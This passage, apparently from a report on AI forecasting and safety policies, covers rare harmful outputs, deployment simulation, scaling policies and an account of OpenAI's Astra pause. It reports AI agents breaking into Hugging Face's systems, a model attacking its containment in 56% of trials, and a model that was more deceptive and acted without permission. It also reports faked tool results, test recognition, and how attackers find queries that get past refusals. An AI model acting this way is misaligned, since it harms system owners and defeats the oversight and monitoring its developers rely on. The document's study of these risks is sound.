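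If a company had planned to strengthen its security when Cybench scores passed 70%, the forecast would have led it to expect more time than it had.

Forecasts that rely mainly on people's judgement have missed in the same direction, often by more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, included his own forecasts:

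| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
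| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The S-shaped curves in this section are similar: a gain in ability that takes one model from 2% to 4% would take another from 10% to about 18%. Someone who adds the same number of percentage points each year will therefore forecast too little progress while scores are still low.

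Todd's review is biased towards finding that forecasts were too low, because he wrote it in October 2026 and many of the forecasts were for the end of that year. Some forecasts had already been exceeded, but it was too early to show that any of these were too high. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion might turn out to be too high. This bias is far too small to explain the errors in mathematics, though. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the result.

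### Estimating rare harmful answers

Test scores measure which useful tasks a model can do, but for safety, a developer also needs to know how often the model will do something harmful. A developer might test a few thousand queries before releasing a model that will receive billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test could still happen many times a day in use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues including Kaplan, presents a way to estimate such failures in advance. The method resembles a scaling law with the number of queries in place of compute.

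A model's answers to the same query vary, so the researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The more queries people try, the more likely it is that one of them has a much higher elicitation probability than the rest.

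Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, so that Q(1,000) describes the most dangerous query in a typical set of 1,000. The researchers found that it often follows

−log Q(n) = Kn^−m

where K and m are positive constants. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming scores has the same shape. Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers.

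Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The most dangerous one produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the tenth most dangerous does so once in a million. In base 10, −log Q is then 6 for n = 100 and 4 for n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log Q by two thirds.

| Number of queries | −log Q(n) | Chance that the most dangerous query works on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
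| 100 | 6.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | 4.00 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | About 1 in 15 |

If the developer had asked each of its 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers and might have concluded that the model was safe. The curve suggests that among a million similar queries, an attacker would find one with about a 1 in 15 chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is asked.

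The risk of harm can also build up across many queries, even if none is especially dangerous. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 39%.

To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against larger ones. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, however, forecasts for the most dangerous query were off by a factor of about 50 on average (averaged on a logarithmic scale). These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method, so the method tested is the safer of the two.

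Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate quickly from the model's probabilities for each token. A real attacker would accept any wording. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time.

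The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to forecast how often a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When the test had found no instruction that made the model prefer the harmful option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the gap was narrower, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

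These forecasts assume that the queries people send after release resemble the test queries. In the experiments, both sets came from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, and may share a successful trick with thousands of others, so they could reach a dangerous query much sooner than forecast. The researchers also extrapolated over three orders of magnitude at most. They expect the method to work for billions of queries but haven't tested it at that scale.

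The method is cheapest for a model's developer, which has access to the model's token probabilities. An outsider could estimate them by asking the same questions many times, but this would cost much more. The results would help a developer decide where to strengthen a model's refusals, but not how large a model to train or what data to train it on.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

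Test queries are often unlike real ones, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test. OpenAI has tried to avoid both problems with a method it calls Deployment Simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for misbehaviour. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain a certain fault, the researchers forecast the same rate after release.

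They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included producing forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

When the rate of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the right direction 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, did so 54% of the time.

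Those percentages are 12 and 7 of 13 cases, from three releases. The researchers registered their forecasts before knowing the results only for GPT-5.4, which accounts for four of the cases. The simulation got all four right and the standard tests got two. Three of the standard tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where they found no unsafe answers from either model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16.

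The forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were more uneven. The table gives some of them, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
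| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for inventing tool results was a real success, because the rate had tripled and a forecast of no change would have missed the increase. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for information, was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been much closer.

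OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would occur at the same rate as in the previous model. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and less accurate for most of the others. The simulation is still useful because developers most need a forecast when a rate is about to change, but they don't know in advance which rates will change.

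Williams and colleagues trace the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools responded, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the product perfectly.

The researchers registered their forecasts, so readers can see how the analysis changed. They submitted the first version on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and submitted new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Later they found two errors in the figures they were comparing the simulation with, and correcting these reduced the simulation's advantage. They say its lead over the standard tests in predicting rates should no longer count as confirmed.

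The simulated conversations seem realistic. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of standard tests. The method can also find faults that nobody had listed. Applied in hindsight to GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, it would have revealed the problem before release. This is the only example of such a discovery, because OpenAI knows of no other new kind of misbehaviour from the period.

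OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at exactly that rate would occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. Starting from real conversations, a developer could use the method from Jones and colleagues to extrapolate to rarer failures, but nobody has shown that this works.

OpenAI has the best data for these forecasts because it has the conversations, but outsiders can make rougher forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need ways to evaluate models under realistic conditions. They repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private data. About 64%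 of the time, the forecasts from public data correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less.

OpenAI has already used findings from the simulation while developing models and deciding how to release them. Used this way, the method helps make a better product, because customers don't want a chatbot that invents search results. But a rival couldn't use the published rates to work out how much compute to buy.

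### Untrained models, new methods and untested abilities

To simulate a release or measure elicitation probabilities, a developer needs a model that can already answer questions. By then it has spent the money on training, and its own staff may already be using the model. The developer can still use the forecast to decide whether to delay the release or add safeguards, but it's too late to decide whether to train the model. Forecasts from release dates can be made earlier, but they describe the best model that anyone will have at a certain time, so a company can't use them to tell whether its own next training run will produce a model skilled at hacking.

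Forecasts that assume the future will resemble the past become less reliable when training methods change. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models that had improved through more pretraining. They warned that progress could be faster than forecast if developers trained models to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI had begun to do with o1 in 2024. Zhang and colleagues suggest updating their limits whenever too many new models exceed them. That keeps the curve accurate for planners, but a regulator would learn that the old limit was wrong only after developers had released the models that exceeded it.

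Comparisons between models also can't cover an ability that nobody tests, such as a particular step in making a biological weapon. A rise in general ability gives some reason to expect improvement on that step too, but it can't show how close the models are to succeeding.

Deployment Simulation partly avoids this problem, because it searches ordinary conversations for faults that nobody has thought to test for. But the conversations come from users of an older model. They had little reason to ask it for things it couldn't do, so replaying their messages may never reveal that the new model can do them.

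## Safety policies that use compute and predicted ability as triggers

Several AI companies have published policies promising to test their models for dangerous abilities and to strengthen safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. Some early versions required the company to test again whenever training compute had grown by a set amount, and to take further steps if it merely forecast that a model would become dangerous. These policies are the best public evidence of how companies have tried to use predictions for safety, although the companies may not have done everything they promised.

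### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice as many operations as its last one, using a method that needs half as many operations to reach the same loss. The new model has four times the effective compute, because matching it with the old method would take four times as many operations as the last model used. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a similar example, in which three times the compute and a threefold gain in efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

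The developer can count the operations, but it has to estimate the gain in efficiency. One way is to fit a scaling law to models trained by the old method, then calculate how much compute that method would have needed to reach the new model's loss. If the old method follows L(C) = aC^b + c, a model with loss L has an effective compute of ((L − c)/a)^(1/b). The invented curve used earlier, with c = 1.0, a = 0.3 and b = −0.05, gives these values:

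| Effective compute, compared with the last model | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.300 |
| 2 | 1.290 |
| 4 | 1.280 |
| 6 | 1.274 |

Planners do the same calculation to decide whether a new method is worth adopting. A safety policy that uses effective compute therefore depends on the fits the company uses for planning, and errors in those fits carry over to the policy. On this curve, an error of 0.010 in the loss can be enough to miss a doubling of effective compute.

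Effective compute measured this way also leaves out reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss does not depend on it. Outsiders can't easily check the figure without the number of operations used, the model's loss and the old method's curve, which leading developers seldom publish.

### Testing at fixed intervals

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) promised to test its models often enough to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's first policy, published three months earlier, set a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

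| Developer | Increase in effective compute between tests | Tests during a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 times | 6 |
| Anthropic | 4 times | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 2 |

At each interval, staff would test an existing model, which could be a checkpoint saved partway through training. The company only had to assume that a model well below a threshold at one test couldn't get far past it before the next, not predict exactly when a dangerous ability would appear. This assumption is reasonable if abilities grow fairly smoothly, but some have increased suddenly.

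*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objects to Anthropic's interval for this reason. It cites research by Olsson and colleagues in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The essay argues that some other change could therefore make a model more dangerous over a threefold increase or less, which a fourfold interval might miss. It considers OpenAI's interval wiser, provided the company can keep to it.

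That proviso matters because thorough testing is slow. In *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the policy's tests at every doubling but pointed out that getting the most out of a model each time takes time and money. He also doubted that any small team could find everything the internet would find after release. He therefore thought a developer must assume that others will get more out of the model than its testers did, and so set its thresholds lower.

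Anthropic had also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements made after pretraining, but within a year it had trouble keeping to that schedule. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late because the teams wanted to improve their methods, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of better testing (quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*).

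The post accepted the six-month interval for the time being, but raised the concern that when models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster, a test from several months earlier may reveal little about the model a company is about to release. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the tests had missed a significant part of the models' abilities, but that the models were too far below the thresholds for this to matter.

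### Anthropic's safety buffer

Anthropic's first policy also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning that models should start to fail its tests well before they become dangerous. Suppose a company tests its model each time effective compute grows fourfold. The model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, and the company designs a test that models start to fail at 10. At 9.9 units, the model passes. By the next test it has 39.6 units, so it fails, but it is still about a third below the dangerous level. The company then has time to add safeguards before it continues training.

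The margin disappears if the company underestimates the increase in effective compute by a factor of just over 1.5. On the curve above, an error of only about 0.006 in the loss is enough to cause that underestimate.

Designing a test that triggers a warning at the right point is even harder. Staff would have to know which easier task a model can do with a sixth of the effective compute it needs to, say, help somebody make a biological weapon. This requires predicting a specific, rare ability, which is where the method is weakest.

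In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It said its techniques weren't "capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on what it observed and on rough predictions. The company thought the risk was minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

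This admission is some of the best evidence about using such predictions for safety. Anthropic's policy called for them, and its staff included some of the people who invented scaling laws, but the company still had to fall back on judgement. It deserves some credit for saying so, since outsiders probably wouldn't have noticed.

### Duties triggered by a forecast

OpenAI's 2023 framework went further than a testing schedule, because it could require the company to act if a model reached a given risk level, or even if staff only forecast that it would. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously.

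If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach high risk, it had to strengthen its security by the time the model reached that level. For example, if staff had forecast in March that a model would reach high risk in June, they would have had three months to restrict access to the model's parameters and the company's algorithmic secrets. Once the model reached high risk, the company also couldn't continue deploying it until safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to medium. If the forecast was for critical risk, OpenAI had to have enough safeguards in place before development reached that level to bring the risk down to high.

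OpenAI justified this by pointing out that many safeguards take a long time to build, so a company that waits for a bad test result may act too late. Nine months after the GPT-4 report described predictions as useful for safety, OpenAI planned "sustained research related to scaling trends for dangerous capabilities" and required a dedicated team to forecast changes in risk and send monthly reports to the company's leadership and board. In the announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI compared this research to "our earlier success with scaling laws".

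But the framework didn't require a forecast before each training run, or specify how to make one, how confident staff had to be before it counted, or whether anyone outside the company would see it. The company's leadership made the decisions and the board could overrule them, but the forecasters had no veto. Mowshowitz wanted every group involved to have a veto. A company that must take expensive precautions after a firm forecast also has a reason to keep its forecasts vague.

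### What the policies required in 2026

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a chapter on capability assessment, which included a preliminary check to decide whether a comprehensive assessment was due. Version 3.0, a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such chapter. The main commitments in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, include no testing interval based on effective compute.

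Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. These duties mostly depend on staff judging a model that already exists, so a company could meet them without fitting a curve to predict a model's abilities.

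Anthropic's policy still mentions effective compute in a footnote to its capability threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model can cross this threshold if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" and AI has plausibly caused the speed-up. The footnote defines this as two years' normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate. Because expected progress counts, a forecast could trigger the threshold, though Anthropic doesn't describe how it would make one.

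The rewrite also weakened what Anthropic must do after a model crosses a threshold. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, it lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. To apply these conditions, Anthropic has to forecast its competitors' progress as well as its own.

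*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The testing intervals could involve a similar tradeoff. A number that nobody can estimate well may give false comfort, but without one, outsiders have no fixed point at which to ask whether the tests took place.

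On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and Europe, but it says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework sets no interval based on effective compute and does not require forecasts. OpenAI tests models before deployment and decides every six months whether to update its reports on the most capable ones. It may also run lighter tests at "trigger points", such as the release of an updated model.

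OpenAI's newer framework handles uncertainty with caution instead of prediction. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. OpenAI also treats test results as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. A company can apply this precautionary rule without a scaling law, but only once it has a model to test.

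### Compute and forecasts in European law

The European Union's AI Act has a simpler compute trigger. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. A developer can estimate the compute before training with the approximation C ≈ 6ND. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold, while Marin's largest model, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴, is well below it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

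The law counts actual operations and does not adjust for better methods. This makes its threshold much easier to check than one based on effective compute, but models at the threshold will become more capable as methods improve. A company also does not have to predict loss or capabilities to apply the threshold. It only needs to know how many operations it plans to run.

The EU's Code of Practice for these models, which providers can sign to show that they comply, comes closer to requiring forecasts. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. A company could base its estimate on a scaling law, the trend in its past models' test scores, or a survey of its staff.

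OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the code, sets out three risk tiers for cyberattacks but doesn't estimate when a model might reach the next one. OpenAI may have put its estimates in the full version, which goes to regulators. That would prevent the public from using them to plan a rival model, but also from checking their accuracy.

### METR's template for developers below the frontier

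METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* gives scaling laws a bigger role than any of these company policies do. It is a draft for developers whose models are well behind the best, with blanks for a company's own thresholds. METR proposes that these developers can start with tests that take few resources and use forecasts to learn when they will need more demanding ones.

The developer sets score thresholds on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. As long as its models score below every threshold, it needs only the basic safety measures. Meanwhile, it fits scaling laws to estimate how much training compute would take its models over a threshold. It periodically shares forecasts with its chief executive and staff, and every three to six months it discusses its scores and its scaling laws or estimates with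 an outside auditor.

Suppose, for example, that the threshold on a hacking test is 50%, and the developer's models score 20% at 10²² training operations and 30% at 10²³. Using the formula −log(score) = A/C^α, the developer would expect to cross the threshold at about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 80 times its present compute. But if the larger model's true score is 28%, the estimate rises about fivefold, to 4 × 10²⁵. Because a two-point difference changes the estimate this much, the developer would need results from more models and should give its auditor a range.

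Once a model passes one of the thresholds, the developer must repeat its tests for dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. It must also write a "pre-scaleup safety case" before training its leading models further. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. This one must use test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour to show that the next increase in scale won't take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve the case, and the developer must stop if it reaches the limit the case allows.

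METR's template would require a company to make a forecast before training and to let it restrict the run. METR warns that the stricter rules may not be adequate for companies with the most advanced models. The template is also only a proposal, so it isn't evidence that the forecasts would be accurate enough or that a company would obey them. Many of the suggested tests, such as MMLU and HumanEval, are ones that developers already use to compare their products, so a company could use much the same curves to predict how much compute it needs for a competitive model as for a dangerous one.

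### The Astra pause

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed a large training run for safety reasons. In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

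OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. In 2023 the first condition required success "across all software projects", which Mowshowitz considered far too high a bar. A forecaster predicting in 2023 when a model would become Critical would therefore have used a different definition.

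The warning came from tests and expert assessments of Astra itself, most only a few days old. OpenAI's two longer posts about the pause mention no earlier forecast that Astra would reach the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and would pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

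OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave more detail. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, and meanwhile ran "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before going ahead.

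| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said the largest run remained on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical, the first model at that level |

OpenAI says these measures were very expensive and delayed its research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The episode is stronger evidence than a written policy because the company accepted the expense and delay.

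OpenAI used the smaller runs to test whether models would stay within their instructions, and whether its monitors would catch them if they didn't, rather than to make a scaling-law forecast. A small run can be useful for this even without a scaling curve, because a safeguard that fails against a weaker model will probably fail against a stronger one. Success is less informative, because the stronger model may find a way around the safeguard.

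OpenAI published no numerical forecast from this work. It didn't disclose how large the smaller runs were, what results it needed, or how it judged whether they would hold in the large run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Outsiders can't tell from this how much the evidence from small runs influenced the decision to restart, or whether a bad result would have kept the run on hold.

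OpenAI did publish results for Astra itself. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with the usual safeguards off, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task in 56% of trials, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI also found Astra much more likely to stay within what it was authorised to do.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, behaved worse than its predecessor, although extending that trend would have predicted otherwise. OpenAI cancelled its release in September. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Behaviour of this kind seems to depend on the details of training, so two earlier models are a poor basis for predicting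 it.

### Safety cases before further training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to work towards. OpenAI doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

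OpenAI's guidelines deal mainly with training models to behave well, containing them and monitoring them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For example, developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and would stop a run if the model recognised tests more often than a set limit allows. They would also use checkpoints from a frontier run to attack the systems meant to contain the model, and fix any gaps they found. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to using or releasing the finished model.

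For METR's pre-scaleup case, a developer has to argue that the next model will stay below a dangerous threshold unless safeguards are ready, so it must predict the model's capabilities. OpenAI's approach depends more on showing that a training run is contained even if the model is more capable than expected. This requires less forecasting, which is an advantage because forecasts of specific abilities have been poor, but the developer still has to judge how strong the containment needs to be.

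By 18 November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model can move from research to employee use and another before it goes to customers. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be sure the model is aligned, and it keeps frontier training runs off the live internet.

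## Published loss curves as a basis for limits on development

Until late 2026, the leading commercial developers mostly kept the losses of their pretrained models secret. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed that companies use numbers like these to decide when to hold back. OpenAI says loss on held-out text is its main way of tracking progress in pretraining, so the proposal would put a planning measure to use for safety. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measures, and not to pass each one until they have reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December. He was keen to work on shared measures, but he thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that other parts of any scheme would need to make up for them.

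### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI released the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and plotted them by date. The test text is a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki links some of the losses to abilities that appeared at about the same time:

| Loss | Perplexity | Model | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
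| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model that he doesn't name | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | Future models | Unknown |

He chose code because OpenAI currently relies on this measure most. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their ability to predict code a poor indicator of their general ability.

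OpenAI didn't publish the test text, the sizes of the models or the compute used to train them. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the "rare transparency" but wanted to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had at least plotted loss against relative compute. The new graph shows how quickly OpenAI's models have improved, but not how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

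Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR on 24 November. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A developer would need almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the slower rate, but less than five months at the faster one. If developers had agreed in 2025 to stop at 0.70 until they had better monitoring, they would have expected far more time to develop that monitoring than they were likely to get.

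The slower rate is an average over an uneven period. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests two reasons. A training run that continued the old trend would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

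Some of the curve's shape may also reflect how OpenAI measured loss. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, raised this concern about the 2026 acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text. He also reports a concern that the figures may not account for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer put 5% more text into each token, each token would be harder to predict, and an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That increase would be enough to hide two years of progress at METR's slower rate.

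OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. It thinks automation played a smaller part, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

### The case for measuring loss

Pachocki mainly argues that pretraining gives a model abilities nobody planned, and that later training draws them out. If so, a developer that tracks only known abilities will notice new ones late. A falling loss gives a general warning even when nobody knows what to test for.

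Tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-4 had nearly mastered the tests that people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most modern tests would be useless for GPT-2. Two days before OpenAI's post, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Loss doesn't have a top score in the same way, though it can't fall below the irreducible loss.

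A limit on loss would also account for better training methods, which the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations does not. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought loss was a better basis for limits than compute because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from efficiency.

Both companies are especially worried about AI that improves AI. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, described a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, a lower loss means a better model, and better models produce more clever ideas. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics, and that research on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, unless humans oversee it. Loss should reflect advances in pretraining whether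 people or machines make them.

The evidence that lower loss causes the new abilities is weaker. OpenAI's newer models generally have lower losses than its older ones, but they also have better data, more reinforcement learning and better tools. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but asks how much of the link between loss and ability only reflects everything improving over time. GPT-5.2 could do much more than GPT-4 despite a similar loss, which counts against Pachocki's argument. Pachocki acknowledges this when he says that loss leaves out advances made after pretraining.

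No one used loss to predict which abilities would appear, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development, remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which would come at which losses, and Pachocki agrees that it wasn't clear beforehand. His range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess about when the next surprise might come, based on a few earlier ones. A cautious developer might still stop in that range, but it wouldn't know which danger it was avoiding.

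### Comparing loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index

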